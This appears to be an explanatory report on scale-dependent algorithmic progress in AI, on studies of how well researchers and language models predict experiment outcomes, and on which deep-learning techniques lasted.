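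*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines a new method's compute-equivalent gain as a function of computation, f(C). If the old method uses C operations, the new method gets the same result with C / f(C). A technique is scale-dependent if f(C) changes as C grows.

In many experiments, loss falls as a power of the computation. Suppose that two methods have these losses (the numbers are invented):

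old method: loss = 10 · C^(−0.05)

new method: loss = 20 · C^(−0.08)

The new method starts out worse but improves faster as computation, C, increases. The two losses are equal when C^0.03 = 2, which gives a C of about 10^10. To reach the same loss, the older method needs f(C) = C^0.375 / 5,793 times as much computation as the new one.

| Operations (C) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method | Compute-equivalent gain |
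|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 3.98 | 4.58 | 0.17 |
| 10^10 | 3.16 | 3.17 | 0.97 |
| 10^12 | 2.51 | 2.19 | 5.5 |
| 10^14 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 31 |

A test at 10^8 operations would show the new method needing almost six times as much computation as the other. At 10^14 operations it needs about a thirtieth as much. If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale and one small test would be enough. The exponents therefore matter more to a forecaster than any single comparison, and estimating them takes tests at several scales.

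Gains can also shrink or reverse at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study of data filtering, which removes low-quality text before training. Filtering helped when computation was limited, but keeping all the text worked better with enough computation. Unsupervised pretraining followed a similar pattern as labelled data increased, at least in ReLU networks.

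Other techniques hardly work below a certain size. Forethought suggests that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may be one of them. The method strengthens whatever led the model to a correct answer, so a model that almost never succeeds learns very little. An earlier example is the starting weights that Kaiming He's group derived for ReLU, which mattered in a 30-layer network but made little difference in a 14-layer one.

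### From LSTMs to transformers

The best-measured example of scale dependence is the replacement of LSTMs by transformers, introduced in 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in a fixed set of numbers. A transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. It can also process every position at once during training, which suits GPUs.

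Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each type and set dropout to zero, which helped both. They estimated that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 on their text, and fitted curves to the rest:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

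These curves have the same pattern as the invented example. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the computation that large models used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Extrapolating in the other direction, the curves cross near 10^13 operations. The exact figure means little because the fits only begin at 10^16, but the LSTM may well have looked better in a small enough test. These comparisons count only arithmetic operations, so they leave out the time that transformers save by working on all positions at once.

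Most other changes mattered much less. Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| From GELU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| From layer normalisation to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| From normalising after each block to normalising before it | 1.87 |
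| From sinusoidal to rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| From stochastic gradient descent to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05 |

(Position encoding tells a transformer the order of the tokens.)

Multiplying the efficiency gains measured for individual changes overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues undid four modern changes at once, to the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 3.55-fold improvement in efficiency for the modern version, but the measured improvement was only 1.33-fold. When they included the switch from LSTMs, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

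They explain this by comparing a neural network to a car. An engine from a Model T would probably work worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't fit it. Similarly, removing one component from a modern network makes the components chosen to go with it work less well, so the missing one looks more valuable than it was. If that is right, a forecaster can't add up the gains from ten papers and expect a model that uses all ten techniques to improve by the total.

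The exact size of the discrepancy is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain from the four changes of 1.33 when they compared fitted curves, but 2.7 when they compared individual training runs. The gain also seemed to be about the same at every scale tested, since the exponents were 0.093 with the changes and 0.089 without them. Such a small difference would change the gain by less than a factor of two between 10^16 and 10^22 operations.

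All these models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the LSTMs may not have performed as well as they could. They had a single layer, which worked better than two at the sizes tested, and were trained by passing error signals back through at most 32 tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs up. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap, as they recently had for stochastic gradient descent. Researchers stop tuning a technique once they abandon it, which can put it at a disadvantage in later comparisons. The experiment also did not include newer recurrent designs.

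### How much do better algorithms contribute?

Researchers have tried to combine all these gains into one rate of algorithmic progress. In 2024 a group led by Anson Ho analysed hundreds of published language models and estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a factor of 100 at small scale, even after adding other researchers' estimates for techniques they hadn't tested.

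Scale dependence could explain most of the difference. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount for notable models in 2023, the total gain came to a factor of 3,360. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and correcting a mistake about how to divide computation between model size and training text contributed another factor of 3.7.

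In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional computation into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much computation would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 another team found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, or 3.2 times each in this case. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments. According to Forethought, the two rules work about equally well when training uses around 10^20 operations, so the error mattered only as models grew.

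The total of 3,360 is rough because it depends on extending the curves to tens of thousands of times as much computation as the largest experiments used. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the same starting point for the curves. This range includes the 2024 estimate of 22,000, so the experiments are consistent with that estimate but can't confirm it. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every version of the calculation.

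Gundlach and colleagues also found that the apparent rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose developers train the same kind of transformer with more computation every year and invent nothing new. Its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM still rises by about 63% a year, but its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, which comes from using a mixture of experts.

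That factor of 2 may be too low. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of a mixture of experts grew with computation. One estimated a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations, and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies reassess progress every few months. If so, they always compare new methods with recent ones, and this dependence on scale distorts their measurements only slightly.

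A newer estimate uses test scores instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and modelled it as

capability = k · log(computation) + b

Here k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training method. The average k was 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

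The plausible range was 1 to 50, mostly because the three Llama families gave different values of k. Ho and colleagues also assumed that k stays the same as algorithms improve, but lacked the data to test this. The assumption rules out the kind of scale dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable models available, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their computation had usually been too high. Anthropic's figures are better evidence than outside estimates because Anthropic knows how much computation it used. They also suggest a bias in outside calculations, because people who overestimate a model's computation will credit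 too much of its performance to computation and too little to algorithms.

Kaplan's account is compatible with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, because algorithms can be the main source of progress even if many of the best ones show their value only in large experiments. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Gundlach and colleagues studied the early stage of training in methods up to 2023 and left out the reinforcement learning that has become important since.

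A reliable figure for overall progress would not help much in choosing between techniques. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, one new architecture and one corrected rule contributed more than all the other changes combined, so someone in 2012 could have predicted the total correctly while being wrong about almost every technique.

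## How well can researchers or AI models predict which ideas will work?

Researchers rarely publish forecasts precise enough to score. But between 2012 and 2016, several leaders of deep learning wrote down what they expected to matter, and enough time has passed to check whether they were right. Since 2025, other groups have asked researchers and language models to predict the results of particular experiments. Those predictions are much easier to score, but making them requires a different skill from predicting which ideas will matter.

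### Forecasts from 2012 to 2016

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton left unsupervised pretraining out of AlexNet in 2012 to keep their experiments simple. They wrote that they expected it to help, especially if more computing power let them enlarge the network without a matching increase in labelled images. This prediction looked wrong in 2015, when vision researchers were pretraining on labels instead, but it looked right by 2022, when unsupervised pretraining had returned to vision in much larger networks. The three were right about the general principle but hadn't specified a method, and the methods that succeeded were different from any available in 2012.

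*Deep Learning of Representations: Looking Forward*, Bengio's 2013 survey, made more predictions than most, including that models would need many more parameters. For several years that looked doubtful. ResNet-152, the deepest network in the entry that won the 2015 ImageNet contest, had about 60 million weights, roughly the same as AlexNet. Language models then grew to hundreds of billions. Bengio also wrote that larger models worked better as long as they had suitable regularisation such as dropout, but this condition stopped mattering once developers trained on text that hardly repeats.

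Bengio also expected the computation needed for larger models to grow much faster than their size, because he thought large networks would be harder to optimise. He cited experiments in which each extra hidden unit removed fewer training errors than the one before. Computation did grow much faster than model size, but because larger models were trained for longer. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, a model ten times as large takes about 100 times the computation.

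The survey's central proposal was conditional computation, in which learned gates switch off most of the network for any given example. Bengio knew that the main obstacle was training a gate in the middle of a network when nobody can try every combination of gates, and he suggested making the gates' choices partly random. Almost nobody used conditional computation in 2016, but mixtures of experts have since made it common in language models. However, Bengio had wanted many gates open at once in varied patterns, whereas the Switch Transformer sends each token to a single expert.

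Another proposal was to train a network to predict any subset of its inputs from any other subset, instead of trying to infer hidden causes. BERT and masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of their input, do something close to this.

Bengio's predictions about particular tools did worse. He wrote that maxout, which he had helped to invent, "appears to open a very promising door" to more efficient training, but several other designs overtook it within about two years. For training on many machines, he favoured letting each machine update the shared weights without waiting for the others, because he thought synchronised updates would leave most machines idle. Synchronised updates later became the usual choice for large models. He also suggested that quantum hardware might be dramatically better at drawing samples from Boltzmann machines. That may be true, but it stopped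 mattering when researchers gave up Boltzmann machines.

In 2015 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton reviewed the field in *Nature*. They expected unsupervised learning, which supervised learning had overshadowed, to become far more important in the longer term. They also expected systems for understanding text to improve a lot by using recurrent networks that attend to one part of the text at a time. The second forecast looked accurate a year later, when Google launched a translation system built this way, but the transformer later used attention without recurrence.

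| Forecast | About three years later | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised pretraining would help image networks (2012) | Looked wrong | Right, with new methods |
| Models would need many more parameters (2013) | Unclear | Right |
| Conditional computation (2013) | Hardly used | Right in principle |
| Maxout would make training more efficient (2013) | Overtaken | Wrong |
| Synchronised training would be too inefficient (2013) | In doubt | Wrong |
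| Unsupervised learning would become far more important (2015) | Right for text, not yet for images | Right |
| Recurrent networks with attention would read text (2015) | Transformers were taking over | Right about attention, wrong about recurrence |

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville wrote in their 2016 textbook that researchers had largely abandoned unsupervised pretraining outside language processing. This accurately described practice at the time, but as a forecast for vision it would have held for about three years.

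The forecasts about principles therefore did better than the forecasts about tools, but it's easy to give the forecasters too much credit for this. Principles are vague, so many different outcomes can fulfil them. None of these forecasts included a probability or a deadline, and a prediction about what will happen "in the longer term" can never be shown to be wrong. Hinton and Bengio had also favoured unsupervised learning for years, and someone who keeps predicting the return of a favourite idea will be right if it ever returns, even without much foresight.

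### Picking the better of two ideas

The best way to avoid vague forecasts is to ask about a result that somebody has already measured. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave forecasters descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training, and asked which won on more of the benchmarks in the paper that compared them. They removed the results from the descriptions and left out ties. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, and every test pair included at least one idea published after the knowledge cut-off of their main model, GPT-4.1.

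The human comparison used 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics. About two-thirds had published on the topic they judged, and they spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 of 45 pairs of ideas (48.9%). A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the training pairs, with a program that found and summarised older papers for it, was right on 29 (64.4%).

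These experts did about as well as random guessing would have. Wen and colleagues also report the score of the best expert on each topic, 60.0%, which they call a ceiling. But they chose the best experts using the same pairs they scored them on. If five people answer nine questions by tossing coins, the best of them will on average get nearly 70% right. The experts also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce. Each matched the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, but each person's own vote counts towards that majority, so five people tossing coins would each match it 69% of the time on average.

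The evidence that the model beats experts is weaker. Random guessing would get 29 or more of the 45 pairs right about 4% of the time, and a gap of seven pairs between two forecasters could easily be luck. Wen and colleagues call these pairs a challenging subset, and the model scored much higher, 77%, on all 1,585 pairs. Experts might also have done better on the full set.

The 77% is a solid result, and nearly all of it came from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% when given the same older papers. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help, because its reasoning on this task was poor to begin with. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 on the same pairs raised its score only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the data did not contain a giveaway that any model could learn.

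Wen and colleagues also tested whether the forecasting model relied on subtler cues. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea did not lead the model to choose it. They also had a language model suggest 289 features that might distinguish winning ideas from losing ones, such as heavier mathematics. The forecasting model's accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the feature favoured the winning idea and 68.5% where it favoured the losing one. The model apparently relies on such features to some extent, with a mild preference for complicated and specialised ideas.

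The hardest test used unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for an earlier study, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The model correctly picked the better of the new idea and its baseline in 21 of 33 cases, or 63.6%. That is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, and a fuller test would compare the model with a rule of always choosing the baseline.

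A larger study suggests that skill of this kind doesn't travel very far. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. They fine-tuned a small open model with 8 billion parameters on most of the pairs and kept 869 for testing. They then tried it on two other collections:

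| Test | Best fine-tuned small model | GPT-5, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks, same years as the training pairs | 77.1% | 61.1% |
| Wen and colleagues' pairs | 67.5% | Not reported |
| Other fields, results from 2024 or later | 49.1% | 46.0% |

Both studies showed the models each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. But a model with a fixed preference, such as always choosing the longer description, would give the same answer both times and score about 50% if that preference were unrelated to quality. So a score of 49.1% is not enough to tell whether a model has any skill at picking the better idea.

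The 77.1% also needs a caveat, because Mule and colleagues did not split their main data by date. The test ideas came from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas, so the training data already contained a good deal of information about which kinds of method did well on each benchmark. Predicting the next method on a leaderboard is harder. Most of their fine-tuned models also tended to choose newer ideas on the pairs with the widest gaps. Newer methods usually win on a leaderboard that covers many years, so a model can score well by estimating how old an idea is. One model's explanations gave an idea's being more recent as a reason for choosing it, although the descriptions contained no dates.

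Both data sets have a more basic limitation for predicting which techniques will last. Wen and colleagues took their labels from papers in which the inventors of one method usually ran the comparison. Narang and colleagues, and later Zhao and colleagues, found that such results often fail to reappear in other code. A model trained on these labels therefore learns to predict which idea will win when its inventors run the test. Ideas that failed outright also seldom reach a published paper.

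### Predicting the size of an improvement

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked language models to estimate numerically how much each experiment would help, then ran the experiments. They started from working programs for eight machine learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes. For half of them, the researchers asked for a change that would sound reasonable but make the score worse, so that the outcomes would be mixed. After they excluded failed runs and unusable answers, 269 changes remained.

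Five models then predicted the new score from the existing program, the idea and the changed code. Bansal and colleagues divided every change by σ, the standard deviation of the changes on that task, to make the tasks comparable. They fitted a straight line:

predicted change = slope × actual change + constant

R² is the share of the variation that the line explains. It ranges from 0 for useless predictions to 1 for predictions that fall exactly on the line. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

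| Model | Right direction | R² | Slope | Average actual change per 1σ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62σ |

These predictions are useful for choosing between ideas before running any experiments. If outcomes follow a bell curve, picking the idea that a model ranks highest achieves √R² of the possible gain over an average idea. For Opus 5.5, that is 70%.

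Bansal and colleagues found that all five models underestimate large effects, since the slope of predicted against actual effects is below 1 for every model. When a change improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2σ on average. Any sensible forecaster with incomplete information would show the same pattern, because the largest results are partly due to luck, which can't be predicted. If Opus 5.5's predictions were perfectly calibrated, its slope would equal its R² of 0.49, but its actual slope is higher.

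A developer knows the prediction but not the result, so they also need the reverse calculation, which gives the average result for each unit of predicted change. This is R² divided by the slope, or 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5. When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of 1σ, the developer should expect about 0.8σ. By this measure, all five models somewhat overestimate the size of changes.

Accuracy also varied a lot by task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on detecting toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds. One of its best predictions was for Random Acts of Pizza, a task in which a program predicts whether a request for a free pizza will succeed. The idea was to use a column with the name of the person who gave the pizza, if known, which nearly reveals whether the request succeeded. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ, and the actual gain was 2.75σ. On dog breeds, it predicted that a stronger penalty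 on large weights would lower the score by 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ. GPT-6 Astra had proposed that change as a harmful one.

The proposers' intentions also predicted results with mixed success. When the instructions asked for improvements, 88% of Fable 5.1's ideas raised the score, compared with only 52% of Kimi K3's.

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so nobody knows how much of the unexplained half is noise that no forecaster could predict. Every run had to finish within 15 minutes, and none involved training a large language model. Such tests would not show the benefit of techniques that depend on scale, even if a model had predicted that benefit well.

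Models may do better when they can learn from experiments as they go. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave a model a research problem and let it design experiments, which a second, fixed model carried out. Each run could use up to 40 hours on a high-end GPU. Sherburn compared how much computation models and human experts needed to reach the same result, using the best expert attempt on each of eight tasks as the standard. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, this measure has doubled about every three months for leading models.

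A researcher who can run 50 small experiments doesn't need to guess right the first time. The first guess matters more when a technique can only be tested by training a very large model, because a single experiment may use most of the budget.

### Judging proposals that nobody has tested

Much AI safety research has no benchmark that settles whether it succeeded, because it concerns the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore measured whether models agree with experienced safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better.

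A language model wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored the proposals again. The estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions and 68% afterward among those who said they were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%.

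The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Since Fable 5 was the best of many models on a small test, its lead could be partly luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. The researchers presumably cared more about whether the work was worth doing.

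A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the 77% measures how often researchers agree on clear cases, and more time wouldn't have changed that. It can't be compared with the 48.9% that Wen and colleagues' experts scored on actual results. When models disagree with safety researchers, the models may have worse judgment, or the researchers may share a mistake.

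Comparing proposals with later research has a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models predicted broad directions well but were much worse at predicting concrete approaches. Bengio's 2013 predictions followed much the same pattern.

*IdeaTaste* acknowledges that a proposal that matches no later paper could still be a good idea that the field missed. To check this, experts judged unmatched proposals without knowing who had written them. They rated the models' proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers. So the gap is probably more than a difference in preferences, although the experts' ratings were also forecasts.

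### From the next result to ten years of use

A model that could predict every benchmark result perfectly would still be a poor guide to which techniques will be in use in ten years. In 2015 it would have correctly predicted that ELU would beat ReLU on CIFAR-100 in its inventors' networks, but developers later adopted GELU and SwiGLU much more widely than ELU. It would also have correctly predicted that dropout would help networks that train repeatedly on the same images.

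A benchmark comparison involves two known ideas, a known task and a fixed model size. To last ten years, a technique also has to compete with everything people invent in the meantime, in networks and on hardware that may be quite different. If, for illustration, there is a 10% chance each year that some change makes the technique unnecessary, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Its current benchmark results contain very little information about that risk.

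Long-term use also depends on what other researchers choose to do, so some groups have tried to predict attention directly. *TastyBench* asked language models which of two papers would gain citations faster. The models did quite badly, and the paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure. Stacked RBMs, which were later abandoned, would have done very well on citations in 2010.

The greatest difficulty in predicting which techniques will last is probably the lack of past examples to learn from. Wen and colleagues' model improved from roughly 50% to 77% accuracy by training on 6,000 finished comparisons, but no such collection exists for ten-year outcomes. Only a few dozen techniques have been standard since 2006, and their outcomes aren't independent, since the rise of the transformer alone decided several of them. The most recent examples with a known ten-year outcome date from 2016,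 before the transformer existed.

Testing a model on older cases is also hard because its training data includes the outcomes. Any model current in 2026 can recall whether ReLU outlasted maxout instead of predicting it. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 2013, but that model would have learned from far less research than today's models. Hindsight also affects human experts, and very few of them have made enough dated ten-year forecasts for anyone to tell skill from luck.

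## What separates the techniques that lasted from those that were dropped?

A list of abandoned techniques isn't enough to explain why researchers abandoned them. For example, the original explanations for layer-wise pretraining and batch normalisation both turned out to be doubtful, but some techniques that lasted had explanations that were no better. A forecaster therefore can't treat a doubtful explanation as a reliable sign that a technique will be dropped.

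Finding real warning signs requires comparing the dropped techniques with ones that lasted. Six techniques still in wide use make a reasonable comparison group: backpropagation, momentum, convolution, attention, residual connections and Adam.

### Residual connections

By 2015, better starting weights and batch normalisation had made it possible to train networks with tens of layers, but beyond a certain depth, extra layers made the results worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) called this the degradation problem in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. The deeper networks also had higher errors on their training data, so overfitting wasn't the cause. A 34-layer network can always match an 18-layer one by copying its layers and using the other 16 to pass the signal through unchanged, but gradient descent failed to find that solution or anything as good.

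Their remedy was to add the input of each small block of layers to its output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F is the function the block computes. For the block to pass x through unchanged, training only has to push its weights towards zero, which is easier than learning to copy x through several nonlinear layers. The addition has no parameters and takes almost no computation.

| ImageNet error | Plain network | With residual connections |
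|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Residual connections made almost no difference at 18 layers but a large difference at 34. He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause, because their plain networks, which lacked the connections, used batch normalisation and had gradients of healthy size when checked. They guessed that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the reason for later work.

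### Adam

Adam is an optimiser that gives every weight its own step size. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square:

m = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

new weight = old weight − α · m / (√v + ε)

The suggested settings are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10^(−8). The full method also corrects m and v for starting at zero. The average m is a form of momentum, and dividing by √v cancels the gradient's overall size, so a weight whose gradient is always 1 and a weight whose gradient is always 0.01 both move by 0.001 per step. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the weight barely moves.

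This helps in the long, narrow valleys that Martens blamed for slow training, because Adam starts out equally fast along the valley and across it if each direction corresponds to a single weight. Adam also helps with inputs that are usually zero, such as counts of rare words. Kingma and Ba found that Adam learned as fast as AdaGrad, an older method designed for such data, and much faster than momentum alone on film reviews represented by word counts. Adam and momentum learned about equally fast with a simple classifier on MNIST.

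### Six possible predictors

The table scores 13 techniques on six traits that might predict survival. In every column, a "yes" should count in the technique's favour.

A problem still arises if large new networks would run into it without a remedy. A technique gains from computation if its advantage persists or grows in larger training runs. Its theory held up if researchers had a good explanation for why it works and still accept that explanation. An easy substitute is a method that does nearly the same job but is simpler or needs less computation.

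| Technique | Lasted? | Problem still arises | Gains from computation | Suits GPUs | Simple | Theory held up | No easy substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Momentum | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Convolution | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adam | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
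| Residual connections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Stacked RBMs | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Sigmoid in hidden layers | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hessian-free optimisation | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SELU | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dropout | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
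| Batch normalisation | No | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| GANs | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |

These judgements were made with hindsight, and another judge would change some of them. "No" in the second column means the technique lost its default role in the settings described earlier, though it may still be in use.

Addressing **a lasting problem** is a poor predictor of whether a technique will last. Six of the seven dropped techniques dealt with problems that large networks still have, such as keeping signals at a steady size. The exception was dropout, which addressed overfitting. That stopped being a problem for language models when developers stopped training on the same data repeatedly. A lasting problem keeps a technique relevant, but also gives other researchers a reason to look for a better solution.

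**Gains from computation** are a better predictor. The best-known argument for it is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which states that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Its examples include chess, Go and speech recognition, where building in human knowledge helped at first but later lost to search or learning methods that could use more computation as it became available. Three of the six lasting techniques clearly gain from computation, compared with none of the seven dropped ones. But six of the 13 entries are "unclear", mostly because nobody has published the measurements, and gains that depend on scale are hard to see in small tests.

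Sutton's rule favours learning over hand-built knowledge, but almost every technique in the table is a learning method, so the rule wouldn't have helped anyone choose between GANs and diffusion models, for example. It also fits some cases poorly. Convolution lasted even though it builds in the human knowledge that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Sutton himself listed it among the few ideas that modern vision systems had kept. The Google network that learned to recognise cats in 2012 was a general learning method running on 16,000 processor cores, yet its training method has disappeared.

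**Suitable hardware** looks more like a minimum requirement. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. GPUs, which engineers designed for graphics, handle the large matrix multiplications in neural networks much better than ordinary processors do. A year after Google's 16,000-core experiment, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

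Hooker's example of a loser is the capsule network, an image classifier designed to recognize rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on other chips, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

Almost everything in the table suits GPUs, including most of the failures, so hardware fit can rule techniques out but doesn't help much in predicting which of the rest will last. Backpropagation shows that it can also mislead over long periods. Hooker dates backpropagation's invention to 1963, about four decades before GPUs made it practical for deep networks. A forecaster in 1990 could have correctly judged it a poor fit for the hardware of the time and wrongly predicted that it would be dropped.

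Hardware can also help successful techniques stay in use. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million over two to three years, so designers favour operations they expect to last. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which generates text by a process like the one used for images. But this effect most directly protects matrix multiplication, since researchers can replace a normalisation method or an optimiser without anyone redesigning a chip.

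Some evidence suggests that **simplicity** helps a technique last. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) compared the plain residual connection with more elaborate versions that put a learned gate or a small convolution on the shortcut. Those versions could have learned to behave exactly like the plain one, but they ended with higher training errors. However, SELU and dropout didn't last, even though each takes about a line of code, and attention did, despite being more complicated than most techniques in the table. Simple techniques are also easy to replace, as the long series of activation functions shows.

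**Sound theory** doesn't separate the groups. Two of the six lasting techniques have a theory that held up, and so do two of the seven dropped ones. Adam is the clearest example of a technique that lasted even though its theory failed. Kingma and Ba offered a proof that it converges on convex problems, which have a single valley. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019) contradicted this with a one-dimensional convex problem on which Adam settles at the worst available point. Such a problem exists for any settings in which β₁ is less than √β₂. Adam's default settings (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999) meet that condition, and so do the settings used for GPT-3 and Llama.

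Developers kept using Adam anyway, and theorists eventually explained why that was reasonable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* that the counterexample uses a problem constructed to make previously chosen settings fail, whereas practitioners start with a problem and then choose the settings. They proved that, for a fixed problem, Adam converges to, or close to, a point where the slope is zero if β₂ is large enough and β₁ is below √β₂. The first version of their proof appeared in 2022, eight years after Adam. A forecaster who relied on the best theory available in 2019 would have predicted trouble for the optimiser later used to train the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

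**Having no easy substitute** best separates the techniques that lasted from those that were dropped. Five of the six lasting techniques have none, compared with one of the seven dropped ones. That one is GANs, which were dropped for diffusion models even though diffusion models take many more passes to produce an image. Adam became the default even though it had an easy substitute in momentum, which needs one running average per weight instead of two and was good enough to train the residual networks of 2015.

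If these six "yes" scores were assigned to the 13 techniques at random, the lasting ones would get at least five of them about 2.5% of the time. With six predictors to choose from, the chance that at least one would do this well by chance is roughly one in seven. The predictor is also partly circular, because a substitute usually becomes known only when it replaces something, as happened with stacked RBMs.

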